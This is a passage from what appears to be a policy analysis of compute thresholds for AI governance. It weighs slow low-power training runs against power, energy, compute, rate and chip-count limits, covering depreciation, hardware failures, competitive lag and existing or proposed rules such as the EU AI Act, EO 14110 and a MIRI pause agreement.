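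The calculation assumes that the developer gets the improvements. An actor that couldn't buy more chips would still benefit from published algorithms. Its best run would last 11 months, and it would need 2.5 years in total to match 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 10 MW. Only an actor cut off from both new chips and new algorithms would need the full 5.2 years.

### How long developers train in practice

Most training runs have been shorter than these limits. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Epoch AI found that training times grew by about 1.4x a year (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x) across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out.

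On that trend, frontier runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies that the typical frontier run lasted around four and a half months in mid-2025, which was already the longest run worth doing by Rahman's estimate for current growth rates. Either developers are close to the point where longer runs stop being worthwhile, or growing budgets matter less than Rahman's formula implies. Epoch AI's view that developers can add chips during a run supports the second explanation.

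In its forecast of power demand, Epoch AI expects growth in training duration to slow to 10–20% a year through 2030, because rapid innovation makes developers want short development cycles. At that pace, runs would not reach 8.6 months before about 2029.

Commercial developers train for months even though they have enough chips to finish a run of the same size sooner. Lee estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs in one month. Developers have used much of the extra capacity to train larger models. Because these companies can expand their sites, their training times are weak evidence of how long a developer would train if it couldn't expand. That developer could get more compute only by training for longer or waiting for better technology.

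### Whether developers plan this way

Past runs show little sign that developers weigh time against technology as the model assumes. In a dataset of 95 runs from 2023 and earlier, the average run used a chip that was about two and a half years old. If developers made this trade-off, longer runs should have used less cost-effective chips, but the data show no such pattern. The longest run lasted six months, which is within all of Sevilla and colleagues' limits. This is only weak support, because many other explanations would also predict runs of less than six months.

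More recent data on chips support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Developers evidently keep using the chips they have. This makes sense because after a run, a company can use a chip to train the next model or serve customers. But Sevilla and colleagues' basic model counts only what the chip contributes to one run.

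Chips also improve in jumps. Epoch AI found that the average price-performance of new chips grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation took over. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the best length for a training run is 10.4 months at the slow rate of chip improvement and 6.7 months at the fast rate. The difference is fairly small because algorithms account for most of g.

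Sevilla and colleagues accept that developers may not plan for an explicit deadline, but argue that competition has a similar effect. Many companies start runs at different times, and in any given quarter the one whose run was closest to the best length will release the most compute-intensive model. Companies that train for much longer or shorter fall behind, whatever their reasons. This is a good argument for treating the best length as a rough ceiling on competitive runs, but a poor way to predict how long a particular company will train.

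They also give reasons why real runs should be shorter than the formula suggests. Developers don't know how fast technology will improve, so it is unwise to commit chips to one long project. Hardware failures and software bugs become a bigger problem as a run gets longer. A company that rents chips also has an incentive to wait and then train briefly on a very large number of them. A power limit removes that option at a single site, since the developer can't make up for a short run with more chips.

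### Upgrades during a run

The case for waiting depends on how much a developer can change after starting. A 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run started now at 10 MW would take 5.2 years if the chips and algorithms stayed the same, or three years if the developer continuously replaced the chips. If the developer could also adopt every new algorithm along the way without losing earlier progress, the run would take 18 months, and waiting would never help.

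No developer could do all of that. Sevilla and colleagues assume that the method is largely fixed at the start, and changing the model design usually means starting again. But developers can change some things during a run, such as the data and parts of the training procedure, and can finish with reinforcement learning methods that didn't exist when it began. For runs that can be updated in these ways, 18 months is a lower bound, and a verifier shouldn't assume that a run that started years ago will produce an obsolete model.

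### Disputed rates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the most important input and the least certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at roughly 2x to 6x a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6x a year from models' benchmark results. Its estimates for three model families range from no improvement to 50x, and its central estimate for frontier models alone is 9x.

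*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges the idea that algorithms improve at a steady rate. An earlier estimate held that they had become 22,000 times as efficient in a decade, or about 2.7x a year. When the researchers tested individual innovations in small experiments, they found a total gain of only 7.9x. They attribute most of the difference to scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a much bigger advantage over its predecessor in large runs than in small ones. They calculate that this one change multiplied efficiency by 352 at the scale of a 2023 model. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data accounts for most of the rest.

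If that is right, past progress came mainly from two changes that developers can't repeat, and future progress could be much slower. But the result depends on extrapolating from small experiments to far larger runs. The next table shows how much the answer changes, with energy efficiency growth held at 1.4x a year.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Best length at fixed power | Time to match 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 10 MW |
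|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.5x | 16 months | 3.2 years |
| 2x | 12 months | 2.6 years |
| 3x | 8.4 months | 2.1 years |
| 6x | 5.6 months | 1.6 years |
| 9x | 4.7 months | 1.4 years |

Faster progress makes long runs less attractive, but it also lets a developer with a small site reach a given capability sooner. A regulator who assumes rapid progress, and concludes that nobody would train for more than five months, has little reason to be reassured, because the developer in the bottom row would still match today's largest known run in less than a year and a half.

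### Developers without a deadline

Sevilla and colleagues' argument depends largely on competition, and not every developer competes. A government that wants a model for its own military or intelligence service doesn't need to release the most impressive system of the quarter. If it wants a particular capability as soon as possible, the calculation for waiting still applies, and the best training length is still 1/g. If it mainly wants to keep its power draw low, it could train for two or three times as long. It might also start immediately because it doubts it can buy better chips later. The formula doesn't limit how long such a government would train, so the practical limits are its patience, the life of its hardware and the risk that someone finds the site.

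The duration to assume therefore depends on whom the rule is meant to stop. About nine months is reasonable for a company in a fast-moving market, though effective compute changes little near its peak, so a year-long run would still get within about 7% of the achievable maximum. For a state evading a treaty, two years is a better starting point, and a limit that fails against a three-year run has little margin.

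## Estimating the cost in hardware and competitive position

A developer who trains on 7,700 chips for a year, instead of 100,000 for a month, gets the model more than eleven months later, and its chips lose value during the run as better ones come onto the market. If either disadvantage were large enough, developers would avoid slow runs on their own, and a power threshold would need much less enforcement. The extra hardware cost is too low to deter them, because the chips in a fast run lose about as much value in total. The harm from the delay ranges from negligible to ruinous, depending on what the developer wants the model for.

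### Depreciation

Suppose new chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, the rate behind Epoch AI's 8.6-month limit on worthwhile runs. A year-old chip then competes with new ones that do the same work for 74% of the price, so it has lost 26% of its value. For N chips and a run of T years, the total loss, counted in chip prices, is

Loss = N × (1 − 1.35^(−T))

In the earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s, a 130 MW cluster has 100,000 chips, and each loses 2.4% of its value in 29 days. The total loss equals the price of about 2,400 chips. A 10 MW cluster has 7,700 chips, and each loses 27% of its value in 380 days, for a total loss equal to the price of about 2,100 chips.

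The chips in the slow run lose slightly less value in total, because a chip loses the most dollars per month when it is new. The difference is small because the loss over short periods is nearly proportional to the number of chips times the duration, and slowing a run down changes neither that product nor the energy used.

The two runs stay close under other assumptions too. The last two rows use straight-line depreciation, which spreads a chip's purchase price evenly over its expected life.

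| How chips lose value | Loss, 100,000 chips for 29 days | Loss, 7,700 chips for 380 days |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance grows 1.06x a year (Rahman's treaty case) | 460 | 450 |
| Price-performance grows 1.35x a year | 2,360 | 2,070 |
| Price-performance grows 1.49x a year (recent trend) | 3,120 | 2,620 |
| Straight-line over six years | 1,320 | 1,340 |
| Straight-line over three years | 2,650 | 2,670 |

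The fast run needs much more capital at the start than the slow run. Rahman assumes $25,000 for an H100, then multiplies by 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the rest of the cluster, which comes to about $50,000 per chip. At that price, the fast run needs $5.0 billion of hardware and loses about $120 million of it to depreciation. The slow run needs $390 million and loses about $100 million. At 10% a year, each developer also pays about $40 million in interest on the money tied up during the run.

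These figures assume that the fast developer has other work for its 100,000 chips on day 30, as a large AI company does. An actor that wants only one model would have to sell the chips, and under a treaty that tracks chips it might not find a buyer. It would then lose the whole purchase price, which is $5.0 billion for the fast run and $390 million for the slow one, so the cost of hardware would become a reason to train slowly.

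### Chip values in 2025 and 2026

The calculation with 1.35x estimates the cost of buying the same computing capability today, which Rajgopal (2026) calls replacement value in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*. A company's accounts show book value, which is the purchase price minus the depreciation charged so far. Exit value is what a buyer would pay for the used chip. These values have diverged since late 2025.

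Investors mostly argue about book value. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta depreciate their AI hardware over five or six years, and that one critic, Brightman, thinks it loses its economic value in about three. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. A verifier doesn't need to settle this dispute, because moving from a six-year to a three-year life doubles the loss for both runs.

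The chips physically last longer than either side assumes. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Google's cloud business retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight, and that neither did so because the chips had stopped working. However, the rent they earn falls over time. Amazon rented out the A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it costs $1.02 to $1.58, a decline of about 18% a year. The current rent is still roughly three times the $0.40 an hour that Zeoli estimates for electricity and space, so the owner has good reason to keep the chip running.

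H100 rents fell even faster at first, from more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 to $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The report attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and to a jump in server prices. In May, *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (Duprey, 2026) quoted Nvidia's finance chief as saying that rents had risen 20% for the H100 that year and 15% for the A100. By November one index stood at about $3.11 an hour, nearly 60% higher than a year earlier, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報.

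If resale values followed rents, a developer who began a year-long run in November 2025 finished it with chips worth more than at the start. The slow run still cost the owner the rent the chips could have earned. At the November 2025 rent of about $1.95 per chip-hour, the 70 million chip-hours of the 10²⁶ FLOP run were worth $137 million. Spread evenly over the following year, while the rent climbed to $3.11, they were worth about $177 million. Slow training therefore cost 30% more in lost rent, which is a modest penalty. When rents fall, slow training costs less in lost rent than fast training.

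One year of shortage is a poor basis for extrapolation. Even the current price is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that transaction price with a median asking price of $3.53 in the same month. 星島日報 also reports a suspicion that tighter credit explains part of the rise in rents, since lenders now advance less money against chips and would-be buyers have to rent. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that rents should be high if old chips keep their value, and finds that the indicators don't support the industry's claim that they do. The rise in rents has weakened that argument but not settled it, as the H100 still rents for less than it did in September 2024.

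Purchase prices are also unstable. Philpot writes in *Used GPUs for AI* that used H100s sold for up to $50,000 in mid-2024 before their price dropped sharply, while new ones stayed between $25,000 and $40,000 into early 2026.

Chips do eventually lose value as they age. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks advertised rents by chip generation. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are rough because the mix of listings changes from month to month. They suggest that a developer can hold a current chip for a year or two at little cost, but that the chip would lose much more of its value during the 5.2-year run that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires at 10 MW.

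### Interruptions

Sevilla and colleagues count hardware failures among the reasons to keep runs short. A longer run does have more failures if the number of chips is fixed, but a slow run uses fewer chips. If each chip has the same chance of failing in any hour, the expected number of failures is the failure rate times the total chip-hours, which is the same for a slow run and a fast one.

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 is the standard reference. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, according to the breakdown in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), with faulty processors at 30% and faulty memory at 17%. At that rate the example looks like this:

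| | 100,000 chips | 7,700 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Planned duration | 29 days | 380 days |
| Chip-hours | 70 million | 70 million |
| Expected interruptions | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Average time between interruptions | 30 minutes | 6.6 hours |
| Share of time lost if each takes 10 minutes to fix | 33% | 2.5% |

The last row matters most. Because the chips work in step, a failure in one stops them all until the developer restarts the run from its last saved state. One failure idles 100,000 chips in the fast run and 7,700 in the slow one.

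*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta measured a recovery time of ten minutes on a very large cluster and expected a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. Only eight of every 18 minutes would then go into training, or 44% of the time, compared with the 95–97% Meta had managed on about 32,000 chips. Part of the difference comes from the restart itself, since reconnecting the chips takes 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Meta raised the productive share to 80% by letting the unaffected copies of the model continue while one recovers.

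If the 29-day run is productive only 80% of the time, it takes 36 days, and at 44% it takes 65. A slow run loses little time this way. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also describes ByteDance's ByteRobust system, which kept 9,600 chips productive for 97% of a three-month period. Reliability therefore favours the slow run, and the fast one may need noticeably more chip-hours than the simple formula gives.

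The failure rate varies between clusters. Meta's 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day is one per 83,000 chip-hours, assuming eight chips per server. A failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips is one per 30,000 chip-hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, or one per 39,000 chip-hours. At these rates, the example run would have between 840 and 2,300 interruptions.

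Some errors damage the model without stopping the run. In Meta's run on 32,000 chips, 37 interruptions involved corrupted numbers. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. A small team could lose weeks of a slow run to a fault like that, although it would have fewer servers to search.

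### Worn-out chips and spare parts

Interruptions rarely involve a dead chip. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies of how often developers could resolve a failure by restarting on the same hardware. Restarting resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 chips. At those rates, between about 380 and 1,080 of the 1,400 interruptions in the example would need at least a hardware reset, and only some of those would need a new part.

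Figures on actual chip replacements are scarce. Zeoli takes some from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced six cards in total among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The annual replacement rates were 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 8,000 chip-years, so at these rates its developer should expect to replace 30 to 65 chips, however fast the run goes.

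Those rates are probably too low for continuous training. The H100 figure is based on only two replacements. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied the same machine in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* and found that its A100s were busy only about half of the time and its H100s, which were still new, about a fifth. At the high end, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If that rate applies to whole servers, the slow run's 960 or so servers would have 240 to 600 faults in 380 days.

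A developer needs spare machines to cover repairs. Servers with AI chips at Delta were available 99.5% of the time, and one faulty component took a server out of service for 23 hours. Cui and colleagues extrapolate to larger systems and estimate that operators need 5–20% extra capacity to make up for failures. At a site with a power limit, spares use some of the permitted power. If they drew as much power as working chips, a run at 10 MW would take between 400 and 456 days instead of 380. Idle chips draw less, and training tolerates short gaps, so the real delay is probably near the lower end of that range.

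Ageing could raise failure rates over several years, but the available evidence is reassuring for the developer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s at more than 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and according to Zeoli only 0.4% ever had a memory error too large to correct automatically. He traces the popular claim that chips last one to three years under heavy use to a single post quoting an unnamed architect. At Delta's replacement rates, the 5.2-year run at 10 MW would need 140 to 330 new chips, or 2–4% of the original number.

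Obtaining the chips may be harder than paying for them. In early 2026, half of the providers that SemiAnalysis contacted had no H100s or H200s left to rent, even for a customer who wanted only 64. Manufacturers also stop supporting old chips. NVIDIA dropped the V100 from its main software platform eight years after launch. An actor cut off from the vendor would have to run the site on the machines it already had and would lose a little speed every year, but none of these problems would stop a one-year run.

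### How far behind a late model would be

The best available measure of competitive delay is the gap between leading developers and their followers. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. The estimates use different samples, and they can hardly both be accurate now, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Three to seven months is a fair range, though followers may be further behind in actual use than benchmarks suggest.

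The margins between the leading models are smaller. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives the top scores on its general capability index in September 2026 as 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra led in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering.

Now suppose two developers start the same run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 January 2027, and that this is enough to match the frontier. The developer with 100,000 chips finishes at the end of January. The one limited to 10 MW finishes in the middle of January 2028, eleven and a half months later. By then:

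- If open-weight models lag by three months, anyone has been able to download an equivalent since late April 2027.
- If the best Chinese developers lag by seven months, they have had an equivalent since late August. Only with the longest lag on record, 14 months, would the slow run still be ahead of them.
- With algorithms improving 3x a year, a newcomer can train the same model with 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes 100,000 H100s ten days. Cheaper chips bring the cost down to about a quarter of the original.
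- If the leaders' training compute also grows fivefold a year, the slow model has about 7% of the frontier's effective compute. If their compute doesn't grow at all, the figure is 35%.

The price of using a given capability falls even faster than the price of training it. In March 2025 Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50x. Competition from free models lowers prices further. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, which compares eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones, finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. A company that released its model in January 2028 would be trying to sell something its customers could already get for little more than the cost of running it.

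### What the developer wants the model for

This delay is close to fatal for a company that depends on revenue. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to more than $25 billion, as demand for its newest models rose sharply. A company a year behind would miss a market like that entirely. It would do better to declare its site or move somewhere with looser rules. Regulators who set a power threshold can therefore rely on commercial pressure to keep such companies from training slowly.

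A government that wants parity with the leading developers has a similar problem that grows over time. At a fixed 10 MW, effective compute can rise about 4.2x a year, as chips become 40% more efficient and algorithms improve 3x. At the frontier, it rises 15x a year if training compute keeps growing fivefold. The government then falls another five to six months behind each year. The gap would stay constant only if the leaders expanded their training compute no faster than chips become more efficient.

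Both of these developers care about relative position, or how their model compares with everyone else's. An actor who wants a model to guide someone through making a biological weapon cares about its absolute capability, which doesn't depend on what others have. A model good enough for that purpose is still good enough a year later, when better models exist. For this actor, a 10 MW limit only lengthens the training run from 29 days to 380.

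The benefit of the delay depends on the danger. A model that finds flaws in software is less useful to attackers if defenders have spent the year using better models to repair those flaws, so the danger depends partly on how far the model trails the best ones. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen goes out of date more slowly, and the extra year helps only if governments use it, for instance to screen orders for synthetic DNA or to stockpile vaccines.

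As long as open-weight models follow the frontier by a few months, this actor also has a better option than a slow run, which is to wait, download a free model with the capability it wants, and remove the safety training. A power threshold would give almost no protection against such an actor unless something else, such as a treaty or a decision by developers, keeps models with the dangerous capability from becoming public.

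But a treaty that does this also removes most of the competitive penalty. Suppose the strictest proposed ban, on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and algorithms then improve by only 50% a year, as Rahman assumes. The slow run that finishes in January 2028 then has about 65 times the effective compute of the largest new model anyone may legally train. Without the treaty, the same run would have produced a model with 7% of the frontier's effective compute.

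Models from before the ban would still exist, and some were trained with more compute than this run. If the treaty lets their owners keep using them, the evader would start behind its rivals, but they would no longer be advancing. At Rahman's treaty rates, a developer at 10 MW could match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about four years, by waiting just under two and training for just over two. A state that could never catch up by training slowly in an open race could do so during a pause, and then take the lead.

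## Choosing what the threshold should measure

A slow training run can stay under a limit on megawatts, but a rule could instead limit cumulative energy, total training compute, a site's computing rate or the number of chips. Slowing a run doesn't reduce its cumulative energy or training compute, but outsiders find these harder to measure.

### Five quantities compared

| Quantity | Effect of a slow run | Who can measure it | Operator's cooperation |
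|---|---|---|---|
| Peak power | Falls in proportion | Satellite analysts (roughly), the utility, inspectors with a meter | Not needed for a rough estimate |
| Cumulative energy | Roughly unchanged | The utility, inspectors with a meter | Not needed if all power comes from the grid |
| Total training compute | Unchanged | The developer, its cloud provider, inspectors with access to records | Needed, unless a cloud provider has the records |
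| Computing rate | Falls in proportion | A cloud provider, anyone with a list of the chips | Needed to confirm the list on site |
| Number of chips | Falls in proportion | Manufacturers, sellers, inspectors | Needed for a count on site, but not for sales records |

Energy and training compute are totals over the whole run, so someone has to keep records throughout it. An inspector can measure the other three in a single visit, but a slow run lowers all of them.

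Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by the access they require. Satellites require no permission, aircraft require access to the airspace, and power records require the utility's cooperation. In a hostile country, a verifier may have only satellites, which show roughly how much power a site could draw but not how much energy it has used.

Sales records are the other source that doesn't depend on the operator. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That roughly limits how much computing capacity could be hidden, but a 10 MW slow run uses only 7,700 H100s, less than 1% of the unaccounted-for chips.

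Total training compute comes closest to what regulators care about, and there are two ways to calculate it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls them the hardware-based and parameter-based approaches. The hardware-based approach, which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets out in general form, multiplies the number of chips by their effective rate and the duration of the run, so slowing a run down doesn't change the result. The parameter-based approach uses the size of the model and the amount of training data instead, so an inspector can calculate a declared run's compute both ways and check whether the results agree.

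This works only for declared runs. To find undeclared ones, Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. A slow run doesn't need a large cluster, so regulators may not find it even though a rule on total compute legally covers it.

### What existing rules count

The main AI laws count total training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and, as Rahman notes, sets penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act also counts total compute. Training slowly does not make any of these laws easier to avoid.

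However, a slow run reaches the threshold later. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP passes the EU's threshold after three days at 130 MW and 38 days at 10 MW. If a regulator learns of the run only then, the slow developer has had five extra weeks without supervision. Erben and colleagues propose that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining, which would remove the delay for anyone who complies.

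US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, used both total compute and computing rate. The text in the Federal Register (2023) combines them in two different ways, only one of which would have covered a slow run.

Section 4.2(b), which covers reports to the government in general, treats training compute and cluster capacity as separate triggers. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also had to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A slow run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have met the first condition, whatever the size of its cluster.

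Section 4.2(c)(iii) covered foreign customers who trained models with US cloud providers. To qualify, a model had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and be trained on a cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A foreign customer could have rented 7,700 H100s for somewhat over a year and passed 10²⁶ FLOP without meeting the second condition. Even a fast run on 100,000 H100s would have fallen just short of the required capacity, unless the government counted the chips' higher 8-bit rate, which was possible because the order didn't specify a number format.

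Both definitions were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce could have replaced them. But they show that a drafter who adds a rate condition to a rule on total compute should let either condition trigger the rule. If a run has to meet both, the rate condition exempts every slow run.

Official texts rarely set thresholds in terms of power. One exception is a White House executive order meant to speed up data centre construction, which covers facilities that need more than 100 MW of new load for AI. The order isn't a safety rule, and its threshold would work poorly as one because a site just below 100 MW, at 1.5 kW per H100, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks.

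### Which computation counts towards the total

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run. The EU Act also includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The difference can be large, since reinforcement learning for the model Beam took more than twice as many chip-hours as its pretraining.

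The gap is bigger when a developer builds on somebody else's model. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson* how Thomson Reuters further trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B on at most 368 NVIDIA B200 chips. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The resulting model averaged 78.5% on the developers' own set of benchmarks, which leans towards legal work, compared with 73.0% for the original model and 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

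If all 368 chips trained for three weeks at 40% of their 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s each, the run used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a small fraction of any legal threshold, and the site would have drawn less than 1 MW. A rule that ignored the computation used to train Qwen would classify a near-frontier model as minor.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) would prevent this by adding the compute used to train the original model to the compute used to fine-tune it. If a model learns from the outputs of a larger one, the larger model's training counts too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strict agreement that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Since many larger models already exist and anyone can download some of them, they add a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for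 further training of models that predate the agreement.

### Deriving a rate limit from a duration

Total compute is the better quantity for a law, but a verifier who can't see the developer's records may have to use a rate. The limit then has to be low enough that no developer would accept the time a prohibited run takes:

rate limit = compute of concern ÷ longest run the rule must catch

Anyone who stays below this rate needs longer than that duration to reach the compute of concern. The calculation for a power limit uses the run's energy instead of its FLOP. The table assumes H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic and average facility power of 1.3 kW per chip.

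| Longest run to catch | Rate limit for 10²⁵ FLOP | H100s (power) | Rate limit for 10²⁶ FLOP | H100s (power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1,070 (1.4 MW) | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10,700 (14 MW) |
| 2 years | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 400 (0.5 MW) | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 4,000 (5.2 MW) |
| 3 years | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 270 (0.3 MW) | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2,700 (3.5 MW) |
| 4 years | 7.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 200 (0.3 MW) | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 2,000 (2.6 MW) |

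The table gives the rates a run would have to sustain. An inspector with a list of chips can calculate their theoretical capacity, so a limit on capacity should be the sustained rate divided by the utilisation. For 10²⁶ FLOP over two years, the limit would be 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Only one of the eight limits is above 10 MW, the size at which satellite surveillance is known to work. A rule against runs of 10²⁶ FLOP could rely on satellites if no developer trained for more than nine months, but not if some trained for two years. For 10²⁵ FLOP, even the nine-month limit is far below 10 MW.

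Low power limits would also cover many data centres, most of which have nothing to do with training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At these sizes, a limit on AI chips or on their computing rate is more practical because it leaves out data centres without such chips.

A cautious regulator should also assume a more capable developer. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 does two and a half times as many operations per second as the table assumes. All the chip and power limits must then fall by the same factor, so the two-year limit for 10²⁶ FLOP becomes 1,600 H100s or 2.1 MW.

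### The durations behind proposed limits

Scher and colleagues used this reasoning to set their own limit. Their agreement would require owners to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and place it under monitoring. They calculate that 16 H100s, at 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the banned 10²⁴. Under the table's more modest assumptions, a cluster could have 40 chips and still take two years to reach 10²⁴.

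Other proposals also specify both a total and a rate. Dividing the total by the rate gives the length of run that each pair would catch. Koopmanschap and Barten list two such pairs. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit anything above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. *Keep the Future Human* sets the same total and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but its rate limit applies to running a model, not training it.

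| Rule or proposal | Total | Rate | Time to reach the total at full 16-bit capacity | Time at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 12 days | 29 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 116 days | 289 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | 2.0 years | 5.0 years |

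A regulator should use the shorter times, because a chip at 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic does as many operations per second as it would at full capacity in 16-bit arithmetic. By this measure, the cluster threshold in the executive order would have caught only runs of less than two weeks, though it was useful for finding the largest sites. The limit in *A Narrow Path* would keep a three-year run from reaching 10²⁷ FLOP, but a cluster at that limit could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months.

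The agreement by Scher and colleagues has a similar gap. Its cluster limit suits the ban on new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but not the limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of older models. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. To make the lower limit take two years to reach as well, the cluster limit would have to be one or two H100s, which hobbyists and small laboratories could easily exceed. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly to avoid this, and because smaller clusters are harder to find. Their other safeguards, such as whistleblower programmes and monitoring of chip sales, would therefore have to enforce the 10²³ limit.

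A limit on each cluster also gives developers a reason to use several. Under the agreement, chips count as one cluster if they share a site, a fast connection or a workload, but inspectors would have to prove that they do. Rahman estimates the cost of training over ordinary internet connections on clusters that are each within the 16-H100 limit, with up to two years for the run. Two such clusters, costing $1.6 million, would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁵ would take 34 clusters and $31 million, and reaching 10²⁶ would take 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion. A single cluster of 1,600 H100s, at about $50,000 per chip, could reach 10²⁶ in two years for $80 million. The cluster limit is therefore a serious obstacle to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but a weak one to a run of 10²⁴, the level the agreement bans.

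The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the proposal originated, has since tightened the definition. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a cluster now also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Before the change, a cluster of 50 older A100s stayed within the limit on computing rate but had three times that much memory. MIRI estimates that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret distributed run at the frontier and requires five times as many clusters.

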